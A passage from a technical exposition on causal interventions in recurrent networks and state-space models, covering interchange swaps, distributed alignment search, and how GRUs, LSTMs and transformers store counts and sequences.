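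An edit to the state at step $t$ can reach later tokens by two routes. One runs through the edited layer's own later states. The other runs through the layer's output at step $t$ into the layers above and continues in their stored states. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, separate these routes by computing two Jacobians from a layer's state to the final residual stream, each averaged over 1,000 text passages. The full-path Jacobian includes both routes, while the readout-only Jacobian leaves out the layer's own later states. Because both are averages, they describe typical sensitivity and may be inaccurate for a large swap on a particular prompt.

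The exact formula requires fixed tokens. If the edit changes a token that the model generates, the lower layers receive a different input at the next step.

### An edit to the residual stream

A residual edit at one token reaches later tokens differently. It changes the higher layers at that token, and from there it can continue only through what those layers store, in their recurrent states and convolution buffers. Beyond the next few tokens, only the recurrent states can carry the change. In a higher layer, the edit at token $t$ changes the state by

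$$s'_t - s_t = (A'_t - A_t)\,s_{t-1} + (B'_t x'_t - B_t x_t),$$

where the primes mark values in the edited run. The earlier state $s_{t-1}$ is the same in both runs. Everything that earlier tokens stored is therefore still there, except for what the changed retention factor removes.

This can make a residual edit fail even when it targets the right information. Suppose one entry of a layer's state is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and the corresponding entry of $A$ is −1. Gu and Dao's formulas then give

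$$s_t = e^{-\Delta_t}\,s_{t-1} + \big(1 - e^{-\Delta_t}\big)\,v_t,$$

where $v_t$ is the value that the current token contributes. The same step size controls both how much the layer keeps and how much it writes. At a token with $\Delta_t = 0.01$, the layer keeps 99 percent of the old value and gives the new one a weight of 1 percent. If a residual edit changes $v_t$ to −1 at that token, the state falls from 1 to 0.98, which still means "singular". Repeating the edit at every token would take 70 tokens to make the state negative. A single edit could do it only by also raising $\Delta_t$ above 0.69. Replacing the state itself with −1 avoids the problem.

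An experiment on two Mamba-2 language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters shows how much the step size matters. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave the models a name to look up and then a phone book, so in principle the models needed to store only one number. In a second version of the task, they put a marker word before the correct entry, which more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long phone books.

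The team then copied the step sizes at about ten tokens, the digits of the correct number, from the run with the marker into the run without it. This raised accuracy almost to the level with the marker, and the reverse swap lowered it to the level without the marker. Multiplying the step sizes at those tokens by a large enough constant made retrieval nearly perfect. The layers' step sizes at these few tokens thus determined whether the number was still available at the end.

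The layer at which an edit is made matters as much as the token. Without the marker, classifiers could not reliably tell from a token's representation whether it belonged to the correct entry until nearly ten layers into the model, and this information appeared in the step sizes only several layers after that. But when Yarden and colleagues swapped the step sizes in progressively more layers from the bottom up, accuracy improved mostly from the swaps in the early and middle layers. A residual edit above those layers would come too late to change what they store.

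### Why a swap may change nothing

If a swap leaves the answer unchanged, the location may be unrelated to the variable, the edit may have faded or been overwritten, or the network may hold a second copy of the variable. The easiest check is to record the swapped location at every later step and compare its values with those from the unedited run.

| Cause | Difference at the swapped location | Follow-up | Expected result |
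| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decay | Shrinks gradually | Hold the edit at every later step | The answer changes |
| Overwriting | Disappears at one particular step | Swap just after that step | The answer changes |
| Second copy | Persists, or returns to the base value | Swap both copies together | The answer changes |
| Wrong site | May persist | Hold the edit, then swap a full separating set | Only the full swap changes the answer |

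In a Mamba layer with fixed tokens, the recorded retention factors show whether an edit decayed or was overwritten, so no new experiment is needed. If 80 percent of the edit survived to the end, decay and overwriting are unlikely to explain an unchanged answer. The layer also cannot restore the old value from a copy elsewhere, because nothing it writes depends on its own state. A GRU or LSTM can restore it, because its next update depends on the whole state.

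The experimenter needs another swap to tell whether the information has a second copy or the suspected location is wrong. This swap replaces everything in the separating set *except* the suspected location. If it fails but swapping the whole set works, the suspected location carries something that the answer depends on. If it succeeds, the location may be irrelevant or may hold a backup that the network doesn't normally use. Setting the other copy to its average value and repeating the original swap can reveal a backup. If swapping the whole set fails, the problem is in the code or the choice of inputs.

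Interventions held over many steps, like single swaps, should be compared with an unedited run that has the same random inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes networks whose state jumps between clusters under the influence of noise. The experimenters suppressed a small group of "kick neurons" for 60 steps, using the same noise as in the unedited run, and the jumps stopped. Amplifying these neurons made the state overshoot the other cluster, while manipulating control neurons left the jumps in place. Because the noise was identical, it could not account for the difference.

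Some variables need edits at several steps because the network stores a separate record at each step. After an edit at one step, for example, a transformer can still attend to the unedited keys and values of earlier tokens. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) presents a method for swapping information between two networks, including a stepwise version that edits every position from the first token up to a chosen step. But adding edits can also hide an effect. On Mamba-3, Wang and Reid redirected 16 of 90 answers by editing the state alone, and none when they edited the state and residual stream together.

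Freezing later states shows which route an effect takes. The experimenter makes the swap at step $t$ but resets the layer's state to its base value from step $t+1$ on, so any remaining effect must have left through the layer's output at step $t$. Freezing can also reveal effects that cancel each other out. If one route raises an answer's score by 2 and the other lowers it by 2, the swap appears to do nothing until the experimenter blocks one route.

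The same ambiguity exists across layers. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), copying the residual stream from a correct run into an incorrect one, one layer at a time, did not restore the right answer at any layer. The processing may be distributed, or the swaps may have missed a local mechanism. The paper leaves this open and notes that telling the two apart would take swaps across several consecutive layers, swaps of particular directions, and resample ablations.

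### Finding when each part matters

An edit limited to a window of steps falls between a single-step edit and a held one. Moving the window along the run shows when a component matters. *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, a 2026 workshop paper, combines such windows with Jacobians to find circuits in recurrent networks. The method silences neurons during a window to find which ones the task depends on. It then computes the Jacobian at each point along the hidden state's path to map how strongly the neurons influence one another at that moment.

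On synthetic tasks with known mechanisms, the method recovered the right circuits with high precision and was more robust than selecting neurons by correlation. The researchers also applied it to anatomically constrained networks trained on recordings from the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior dataset. The results suggested that VIP cells, a class of inhibitory neurons, help process unexpected stimuli. Their effects occurred at specific times and were missed by static analyses.

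A closely related paper, *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization*, shows the benefit of mapping a network's circuits separately at each moment. One of its networks had to remember a value and change its behaviour when the context changed. During a context switch, the circuit that held the memory stayed stable while a separate gating circuit reorganised. A single map averaged over the run would have made the two circuits harder to tell apart.

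The method finds which neurons matter and when, but silencing neurons does not test a stated algorithm the way a swap does. The Jacobians also describe small changes around the unedited path, so they may not predict the effect of completely silencing a neuron. Future work could use the windows to choose which steps and locations to test with swaps.

### States the network never reaches on its own

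Replacing a full separating set gives the network a state that the source run produced, but replacing only part of the set can create a combination of values that no input produces. Suppose a GRU stores a running total twice, in coordinates $u$ and $v$, which are always equal in ordinary runs. If the base total is 7 and the source total is 8, copying the source value into $u$ alone gives the pair (8, 7).

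Later steps can correct such a mismatch or amplify it. If each update pulls the two coordinates equally towards each other, the pair returns to ordinary states, but with a total 0.5 above the base total instead of the intended 1. A return to ordinary states therefore does not show that the swap worked. If each update instead widens the gap between the coordinates by 20 percent, the gap is more than six times as large after ten steps. In a Mamba layer with fixed tokens, the edited state can only drift back towards the base run, losing the edit as it does.

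*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that unnatural combinations are hard to avoid. If the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, then $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both natural. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the swapped coordinates keeps the result of every possible swap inside it. The paper also tests three common intervention methods on language models, including Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to swap. With all three methods, the edited states were further from the natural ones than natural states were from each other, as measured by the earth mover's distance (the least average movement that turns one cloud of points into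 another).

Such a divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, but it can produce the predicted answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which natural examples of class A activate one of two hidden units, and a third unit is inactive on all natural inputs. Adding the average difference between the classes to an example of class B switched the answer to A, as predicted. In one of the two cases, however, the switch depended entirely on the third unit.

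They also describe "dormant" changes, which have no visible effect in one context but alter the answer in another. These are a particular concern in computations over time, because every later input is a new context. A swap can give the right answer at the next step and cause an unrelated error ten steps later, which scoring only the first answer would miss.

Experiments on text generation give some evidence that swaps differ in how they affect later steps. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), inserting activations from a hallucinated answer into a correct run spoiled the answer up to 2.6 times as often as the reverse swap repaired one. At the best layer for repair, 33 percent of swaps produced the correct answer and 12.5 percent produced neither the correct answer nor the hallucination. With only 24 trials per layer, the true repair rate could plausibly be between 18 and 53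 percent.

To keep swapped states closer to natural ones, Grant and colleagues add a second term to the training objective of DAS. For each swap, they average natural states that have the variable values the swap is meant to produce, then penalise the distance between the swapped state and that average:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}}).$$

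Here $\hat h$ is the swapped state and $h_{\text{CL}}$ is the average, which Grant and colleagues call the counterfactual latent vector. In a language model, a small weight on this term reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. On synthetic data, a version applied only to the causal directions and trained without the usual DAS objective reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. IIA was almost the same, at 0.997 with the usual objective and 0.9988 with the new one, so IIA alone would hardly have been enough to detect the difference. Alignments with less divergence also worked better on classes outside their training set. Grant and colleagues caution that reducing the distance does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive, and they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

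*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying networks that score language-model answers, applies this distinction automatically. It flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the mean of natural activations is more than 2 standard deviations. It then labels the divergence "pernicious" if the patch changes the result by at least 10 percent of the original difference, and "harmless" otherwise.

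Both thresholds are problematic for interchange interventions. In a space with $d$ dimensions, ordinary activations are typically about $\sqrt{d}$ from the mean. With 100 dimensions that distance is 10, so a limit of 2 would flag nearly all of them. The second threshold would label most successful swaps pernicious, because a successful swap is supposed to change the result, and it would pass a dormant change as harmless. For a computation over time, it would be more informative to compare the edited state at each step with natural states that have the predicted variable values at that step.

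## Finding a running count in the hidden state of GRUs and LSTMs

The running-sum networks in the earlier examples were invented, but Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) ran the same kind of test on trained networks in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. They gave GRUs, LSTMs and small transformers a task that an earlier study had used with people whose language lacks number words. Each sequence begins with 1 to 20 demonstration tokens, followed by a trigger token. The network must then produce the same number of response tokens as there were demonstration tokens, followed by an end token. No token stands for a number, so the training data doesn't label the quantity the network has to track.

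The task has three versions. In the Multi-Object version, each demonstration token is one of three symbols chosen at random, and the response token is a fourth symbol. The Single-Object version has one demonstration symbol and one response symbol. The Same-Object version uses the same symbol for both, so only the trigger shows whether a token raises or lowers the count. The training data left out sequences with 4, 9, 14 or 17 objects. Grant and colleagues trained five networks per condition, usually with 128 hidden units, and analysed those that got more than 99 percent of sequences right.

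### Three programs with the same output

Three programs could solve the task. Up-Down has a variable called Count, which goes up by one at each demonstration token and down by one at each response token, and a variable called Phase, which changes at the trigger. It ends the sequence when Count is 0 in the response phase. Up-Up keeps two totals, Demo Count and Resp Count, and stops when they are equal. Context Distributed stores no total and instead goes back over the whole sequence at every step, giving each demonstration token a value of 1 and each response token a value of −1. It stops when the values add up to 0.

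On ordinary inputs the three programs always agree, but a swap can separate them. Suppose the base run has read one demonstration token, the trigger and one response token, so its next output should be the end token. The source run has read three demonstration tokens. In Up-Down, Count is 0 in the base and 3 in the source. Setting it to 3 in the base, while Phase stays at "response", makes the program produce three more responses as Count falls to 2, 1 and 0, and then the end token. Swaps in the rival programs predict something else:

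| Variable swapped | Base value | Source value | Responses still to come |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 0 |
| Count (Up-Down) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Demo Count (Up-Up) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Resp Count (Up-Up) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Value of the latest token (Context Distributed) | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The Demo Count and Context Distributed rows both predict two more responses here. A source with four demonstration tokens would separate them, because the predicted number would rise to three for the Demo Count swap and stay at two for the Context Distributed swap.

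### Fitting one rotation to every step

Grant and colleagues used DAS to look for each variable, with the same rotation at every step. For each swap, they independently picked a step in the base run and a step in the source run from all steps with a demonstration or response token. For example, the count after the third demonstration token could replace the count after the tenth response. A high IIA on such cross-step swaps means the network encodes the count in the same way at different steps and in both phases. In the LSTMs, the rotation covered the whole separating set, which consists of the hidden vector and the memory cell.

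The team fitted each rotation on 10,000 swaps and scored it on new ones. They tried swapping both 16 coordinates and half of all coordinates, and kept whichever worked better. A trial counted as correct only if the network predicted every determined token, meaning all the remaining responses and the end token. If the base run was still in the demonstration phase, the team chose at random how many more demonstration tokens to feed it before the trigger.

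Half of the eligible steps are in each phase, so base and source are in the same phase in about half the pairs. In those pairs, copying the source's entire state would pass the test for Count, and changing nothing would pass the test for Phase. An IIA near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence for either variable. The average results were:

| Network | Task | Count | Phase | Demo Count | Resp Count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
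| GRU | Multi-Object | 0.946 | 0.937 | 0.481 | 0.417 |
| GRU | Single-Object | 0.908 | 0.889 | 0.606 | 0.477 |
| GRU | Same-Object | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.250 | 0.402 |
| LSTM | Multi-Object | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.542 | 0.537 |
| LSTM | Single-Object | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.409 | 0.439 |
| LSTM | Same-Object | 0.958 | 0.950 | 0.860 | 0.801 |

For the Multi-Object and Single-Object tasks, the evidence clearly favours Up-Down. Some of the rival's successes don't distinguish it from Up-Down, because Demo Count and Count are equal while both runs are in the demonstration phase. The path of the hidden state is also consistent with Up-Down. Grant and colleagues plotted one Multi-Object GRU along the two directions in which its state varied most. The state moved along a line during the demonstration, jumped sideways at the trigger, and then moved back along a parallel line.

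In an LSTM with 20 units, two neurons closely followed the count, but swapping both of them gave an IIA of only 0.399, and the errors had no regular pattern, such as always being off by one. Swapping a single coordinate, a linear combination of all 20 neurons, transferred the count correctly in 82.6 percent of trials.

The count is also less exact than an integer in a program. In the 128-unit Multi-Object GRUs, IIA fell fairly smoothly with larger counts and with larger differences between the base and source counts. People show similar size and distance effects when they compare numbers. Small counts are more common in the training data, because every long sequence passes through them, and the swaps used to fit the rotation had the same imbalance. Grant and colleagues suggest that this imbalance may explain the errors at large counts, but they did not test it. The strict scoring may also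 contribute, because a longer continuation has more chances for an error.

As these GRUs trained, accuracy and IIA rose from zero at about the same time and levelled off together. The networks apparently did not first learn some other solution and later replace it with a count. Wider networks had higher IIA, even among those that solved the task. Grant and colleagues speculate that with more dimensions, two variables are more likely to end up at right angles, which a rotation requires.

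### Why a linear map succeeds where a rotation fails

The Same-Object GRUs solve the task as well as the others, but a rotation finds neither program in them. Their IIA for Phase is 0.373, lower than the IIA of about 0.5 that swaps with no effect would give, so some swaps broke runs that they should have left unchanged.

The state of a Same-Object GRU, by contrast, moves along a line during the demonstration, and the trigger then sends it back to the start of a parallel line, which it follows in the *same* direction. Its speed and stopping point depend on the number of objects. Neither Up-Down nor Up-Up describes this well.

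Grant and colleagues then replaced the rotation with a general invertible linear map,

$$z = X(h + b),$$

where $X$ is an invertible matrix and $b$ a constant vector. As before, the experimenter swaps some coordinates of $z$ and maps the result back to a hidden vector. A rotation has to read a variable along the same directions in which it writes it. A general linear map can read along one direction and write along another.

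A state with two numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that Count $c$ moves the state along (1, 0) and Phase $p$, which is 0 in the demonstration and 1 in the response, moves it along (1, 1):

$$h = c\,(1, 0) + p\,(1, 1) = (c + p,\; p).$$

In the earlier example, the base has $c = 0$ and $p = 1$, so its state is (1, 1). The source has $c = 3$ and $p = 0$, so its state is (3, 0). A rotation that writes Count along the correct direction must swap the first number, which gives (3, 1). This state has a Count of 2 instead of 3 because the swap also carried over the difference in Phase, so the network stops one response too early. The linear map computes Count as the first number minus the second. It takes the source's Count of 3, keeps the base's Phase of 1, and produces (4, 1), which has the intended values. No rotation of this two-dimensional space can do the same, because the two variables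 are not at right angles.

With linear maps, IIA for Count and Phase was between 0.988 and 0.995 in every combination of network and task, including the Same-Object GRUs. IIA for Up-Up's two totals was also high, at 0.917 to 0.991 overall and 0.974 and 0.981 in the Same-Object GRUs. The extra flexibility of linear maps gives high IIA for both programs, so these results no longer show which one the network runs.

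Part of the reason is that Count is Demo Count minus Resp Count, so a linear map can convert one program's variables into the other's, even when the network uses only one of the programs. Suppose a network stops based on Count, $c$, alone, but its state also retains the number of responses so far, $r$, in a direction that doesn't affect its output. The state $(c, r)$ is (0, 1) for the base and (3, 0) for the source. A linear map can define Demo Count as $c + r$, which is 1 in the base and 3 in the source. Replacing the base's sum with the source's while keeping $r$ at 1 sets $c$ to 2, so the network produces two more responses, as Up-Up predicts, even though the network runs Up-Down.

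Grant and colleagues therefore conclude that an invertible linear map can recover separate Count and Phase variables from the state of the Same-Object GRUs and use them to control the output. They do not conclude that these GRUs have separate variables in the way the Multi-Object GRUs do.

Linear maps fit some programs better than others. Increment-Up, a program modelled on the path of the Same-Object GRU, has a variable, Progress, that runs from 0 to 20. Each demonstration token adds 1. The trigger resets Progress to 0 and sets the size of the following steps to 20 divided by the number of objects. After four demonstration tokens, for example, each response adds 5, and the fourth brings Progress to 20 and ends the sequence. The linear map reached an IIA of 72.2 percent for Progress in a Multi-Object GRU and 89.4 percent in a Same-Object GRU. The scores are probably lower because Progress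 in the response phase is a ratio of two counts, which no linear map can compute from the counts themselves.

This negative control is only moderately reassuring, because it uses one network per task and 89.4 percent is just 2.3 points below the 91.7 percent for Demo Count in the Multi-Object GRUs. Oddly, the program designed to match the Same-Object GRU's path also fitted that network worse than Up-Down did. Either the program doesn't fully match the path, or IIA under a linear map is a poor guide to which description is right.

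### How much freedom an alignment map should have

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the alignment map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any invertible function, it can align any network with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs lead to different hidden states. The other is, roughly, that for every output, some hidden state leads the rest of the network to produce it. The map can then recognise the input from the hidden state, compute the algorithm's variables itself and, after the swap, return a hidden state that leads to the required output.

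Their experiments show that this is also a practical problem. On the task of comparing two equalities, from the original DAS paper, non-linear maps reached more than 80 percent IIA on untrained networks. On a language task, choosing which of two people in a sentence receives something, they reached 100 percent on untrained language models. They also succeeded on trained models too small to solve the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. The map's simplicity might therefore carry information that IIA alone does not, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade simplicity against IIA.

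A common response is to keep the map linear, as Muratore and Mathis (2026) do in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues for this choice on the grounds that if a linear function can extract information, later parts of the system can probably use it easily. It also reports that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained large language model. But it cites small recurrent networks whose codes are plainly non-linear, which a linear map would miss. So the restriction is a hypothesis about how the network stores information, and it can be wrong for a particular network.

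The 2025 proof does not apply to linear maps, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different weakness in them. In a thought experiment, the paper adds one neuron to a language model. The neuron is 1 if the subject of the sentence is feminine and −1 if it is masculine, and no later part of the model uses it. An alignment map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Swapping "gender" then changes "is" to "are", although gender does not affect which verb form the model produces. The unused $r$ in the counting example works in the same way.

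Sutter and colleagues found such features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a high IIA is necessary for a faithful description but not sufficient, even with a rotation. They also report that Wu and colleagues, replying in 2024 to an earlier paper on such illusions, argued that a swap through unused directions is not inherently a problem. That seems right if the aim is to control the output, but the counting example shows how such a swap can give the wrong answer about which variable the network uses.

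Muratore and Mathis point out that, whatever map is used, IIA is computed only from the algorithm's output, not its internal variables. Their own method doesn't use an algorithm. The experimenter lists the possible answers and states how a swap should change them, and the method learns a subspace from that. On a standard benchmark, it performed about as well as DAS-style training with a full algorithm. If a search can succeed without an algorithm, its success cannot confirm the algorithm's details, except where those details change the predicted outputs.

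*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) restricts the search in another way. It records how swaps at many candidate locations change the output and matches these effects to those the algorithm predicts, without learning a rotation. In a GRU that adds 4-bit binary numbers, this located the carries accurately, and the directions of greatest variation worked better than single neurons. Chang and colleagues caution that a high IIA supports the match only for the pairs they tested.

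One control for a high IIA is to fit the same kind of map to untrained networks, which shows how high an IIA the search can reach without any learned computation. The counting study comes close to this for rotations, because IIA started near zero and rose only as the GRUs learned the task. Its linear maps would need the same comparison. This control would not detect an unused direction such as $r$, because a trained network may contain directions that an untrained one lacks.

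Testing on held-out values and steps guards against memorisation, but testing only on new pairs is not enough. In the Single-Object and Same-Object tasks, a recurrent network can be in at most 230 different states at the steps used for swaps, with 20 in the demonstration phase and 210 in the response phase (one for each combination of total and responses so far). The 10,000 training swaps cover practically all of these states, so the test swaps only pair them in new ways. If the map were fitted on counts up to 10 and tested on counts from 11 to 20, it would be much harder to pass by memorising. A linear map that reads $c + r$ could still pass, since the sum works for any count.

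Rival programs do expose that problem, since Up-Down and Up-Up both fit well. Restricting the map to fewer coordinates can help separate them. When Grant and colleagues let the linear map swap only one coordinate, IIA in the Multi-Object GRUs was 0.944 for Count, but 0.758 for Demo Count and 0.834 for Resp Count. In the Multi-Object LSTMs, the restriction made little difference, with IIA of 0.924 for Count, 0.912 for Demo Count and 0.949 for Resp Count. A more direct check would be to set the suspect direction to its average value in an ordinary run. If the output stays the same but the swap fails when that direction is held fixed, the map was relying on information that the network does not use.

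These controls do not show whether the swapped states resemble natural ones. Grant and colleagues studied that separate problem in their work on divergent representations.

### Transformers that count again at every step

One experiment in the counting study replaces the entire latest hidden state with one from another run, so it needs no alignment map. A one-layer GRU must then continue as the other run would, because its hidden vector is a separating set, meaning that the past affects later outputs only through that vector. A transformer's latest hidden state is not a separating set, so the same swap tests whether that state still summarises the past.

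Grant and colleagues tested transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. They replaced the entire residual stream after the first layer at the latest response token. Such a network could keep a running count for the next step only there, because a token has no information from other tokens before the first attention operation and cannot pass any on after the second. The transformers kept to their original continuation in 96.4 percent of trials, so the latest state did not carry the count forward. DAS gave a consistent result, with an IIA of only 0.11 to 0.13 for Count.

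What they do instead resembles Context Distributed, which the paper calls "anti-Markovian" because it does not rely on a state that summarises the past. The evidence is clearest in a one-layer transformer without position information, trained on a simplified task with no trigger. For a response token, attention computes a weighted average over all tokens so far:

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i v_i}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

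Here $v_i$ is what token $i$ contributes and $s_i$ is its weight. Without position information, all demonstration tokens contribute equally, and so do all response tokens. If every token has the same weight, and demonstration tokens have a value of 1 and response tokens a value of −1, then two demonstration tokens and one response token average to 1/3. Adding the contribution of one more response token brings the average to 0, so the network should stop one token earlier. Grant and colleagues added and removed contributions in this way, and the end token moved to the predicted place every time.

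The results are less clear for transformers with position information. When Grant and colleagues swapped the value of a single input token, as in the last row of the first table, IIA was 0.800. Response tokens also gave surprisingly little attention to earlier responses. The network could partly be using positions to track how far it had got. To break the link between position and count, the team trained other transformers on sequences with meaningless filler tokens among the demonstrations. IIA for the token values rose to 0.935, and replacing the latest state still left the continuation unchanged in 94.9 percent of trials.

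The paper also proves that a shallow transformer has to avoid one kind of solution. Let the running state after token $i$ be

$$s_i = g(s_{i-1}, x_i),$$

and suppose that a layer can compute $s_i$ at position $i$ only if the previous layer already holds $s_{i-1}$ at the position before. The starting state $s_0$ is available before the first layer. The first attention layer can then produce $s_1$, the second $s_2$, and so on, so holding $s_t$ at position $t$ takes at least $t$ attention layers. A sequence with 20 demonstrations and 20 responses would need about 40 layers, and these transformers have two.

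The theorem depends heavily on its assumption that the state advances one step per layer. A shallow transformer could still compute a total, because numbers can be added in any order. One layer could add neighbouring pairs and the next could add the results, giving the total of eight tokens in three layers. Attention can even average over all earlier tokens at once, as the one-layer network does. The bound is more restrictive for updates that have no such shortcut, and it applies only within a single forward pass. Grant and colleagues point out that a transformer that outputs its intermediate results can carry a cumulative state in that output.

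### Exchanging states between networks

Two networks can both contain a count and still encode it differently. Model Alignment Search, the method by Grant mentioned earlier, tests this by taking the source value from a different network. It learns one rotation, with a scaling factor, for each network. A swap then takes the chosen coordinates from network $j$ and the rest from network $i$:

$$h' = Q_i^{-1}\big[(I - P)\,Q_i h_b + P\,Q_j h_s\big].$$

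The training includes swaps in both directions and swaps within each network, and the reported IIA is that of the worst direction.

Exchanging hidden states worked between GRUs trained on the Multi-Object task from different random starting weights, and as few as four coordinates were enough to transfer their behaviour. Exchanges between GRUs and transformers had a low IIA, as expected if the transformers keep no running count in their hidden states. Two standard similarity measures, which compare patterns of activity without intervening, made the hidden states look more alike than these exchanges did.

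Grant also compared GRUs trained on related tasks. One task required the number of objects modulo 4, and another required the number rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Within each of these networks and the Multi-Object GRUs, DAS found a single numeric variable. But swaps between networks trained on different tasks worked less well than swaps within one network, so these GRUs did not share a common code for number.

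The same paper also tests model stitching, a less constrained exchange that learns a one-way map from one network's state to a complete state for another. Between Multi-Object GRUs, stitching worked almost perfectly with a map of rank 2, so only two independent numbers passed between the networks. Stitching can succeed this easily because it overwrites the receiving network's whole state, and so needs just one suitable state for each required behaviour. It can also draw on directions that the sending network never uses. Grant's method has to leave part of the receiving state in place and work both ways, so its successes are stronger evidence that two networks encode the count in matching ways.

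## Finding a stored sequence in a GRU's hidden state

Remembering a list is harder for a network than keeping a running count, because the state has to hold many values and their order instead of one number. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) looked for the stored items in GRUs and found that the way they were stored depended on the size of the network.

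Their GRUs read sequences of one to nine tokens, chosen at random from 30 symbols with repeats allowed. After a start signal, the network had to repeat the sequence, receiving each token it produced as its next input. The team trained five networks at each of six sizes, from 48 to 1,024 hidden units. The smallest networks repeated 95 percent of new sequences without a mistake, those with 64 units repeated 97 percent, and the larger ones repeated practically all of them.

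Information about the input reaches the output only through the hidden vector after the last input token, so swapping the whole vector would just make the network output the source sequence. To test how the network stores the sequence, an experimenter has to find the part of the vector that holds a single token, such as the third, and nothing else.

### Swaps with a known answer

Csordás and colleagues began with the sequence that a successful swap should produce. They selected each position in this target with a probability of one half. The base was a copy of the target with random tokens at the selected positions, and the source was a copy with random tokens everywhere else. In their example, the selected positions are 1 and 3:

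| Sequence | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | b | d | a | c |
| Base | X | d | Y | c |
| Source | b | 4 | a | 1 |

If the swap transfers exactly the tokens at positions 1 and 3, the network outputs "b d a c", a sequence it was not given in either run. If the swap transfers too little, X or Y remains in the output, and if it transfers too much, 4 or 1 appears. Only a complete match with the target counted as a success.

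DAS can learn the rotation for such a swap, but researchers still have to choose how many rotated coordinates belong to each position. Equal shares might be wrong. Every sequence has a first token but only one in nine has a ninth, so a network might use more coordinates for early positions. The team therefore made the assignment learnable too. Each rotated coordinate has ten scores, one for each of the nine positions and one for "no position", which covers other information such as the length of the sequence. The Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest, so each coordinate belongs to one group at a time. Picking the highest score has no useful derivative, so training uses the derivative of a smooth version instead. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation and the scores together.

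The team tested three hypotheses about the stored list, with these average accuracies:

| Hypothesis | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A separate subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| A separate subspace for each adjacent pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shared directions, with a different magnitude for each position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

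Networks with 512 or more units have a separate subspace for each position, or something that works like one. Smaller networks solve the task almost as well, but the search found no such subspaces in them.

The pair hypothesis fits the middle-sized networks. A network could store "b d a c" as the pairs (b, d), (d, a) and (a, c). After writing d, it would look up the pair that begins with d and write a. This can't be the whole method, because a repeated token makes the lookup ambiguous, and about 74 percent of nine-token sequences contain a repeat. To test the hypothesis, the team changed one token at a time by replacing both pairs that contain it, so the source had to match the base at the neighbouring positions. Changing several tokens at once would have replaced most of the state and made the test too easy.

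### Storing tokens at different magnitudes

The idea for the remaining hypothesis came from the GRU's update gate, which determines how much of each new token the network writes into its state:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \circ h_{t-1} + z_t \circ u_t.$$

Here $z_t$ is the gate and $u_t$ is the candidate for the new content. In a network with 1,024 units, the gates of different units closed sharply at different positions, and each unit then kept its value. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together. Suppose the gate values for three tokens are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and each candidate depends only on the current token. The final state is then a sum of the three candidates with weights of about 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, so the sizes of the weights encode the order of the tokens.

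A state with two numbers is enough to show how a network could read such a list. Let the tokens a, b, c and d be the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and let the three positions have scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence "b a b" is then

$$h = 1\,(0, 1) + 0.1\,(1, 0) + 0.01\,(0, 1) = (0.10,\; 1.01).$$

At each step, the network writes the token whose direction best matches the state. It then receives that token as input and subtracts it at the scale for that position:

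| Writing step | State | Token written | Subtracted afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.10, 1.01) | b | 1 × (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0.10, 0.01) | a | 0.1 × (1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0.01) | b | 0.01 × (0, 1) |

Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation because the network peels off one layer at a time. They also built a toy model in which each scale is 0.4 times the previous one. At any point, the later scales add up to less than 0.67 times the current one, so if the token vectors have similar lengths, the later tokens together cannot outweigh the one due next. When the model starts writing the sequence, the scale returns to its first value but with a negative sign, so each token fed back in cancels its own earlier contribution. All five training runs of the toy model reached perfect accuracy.

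No linear subspace of such a state holds the third token alone. Reading the state along a direction $v$ gives

$$v \cdot h = v \cdot x_1 + 0.1\,(v \cdot x_2) + 0.01\,(v \cdot x_3),$$

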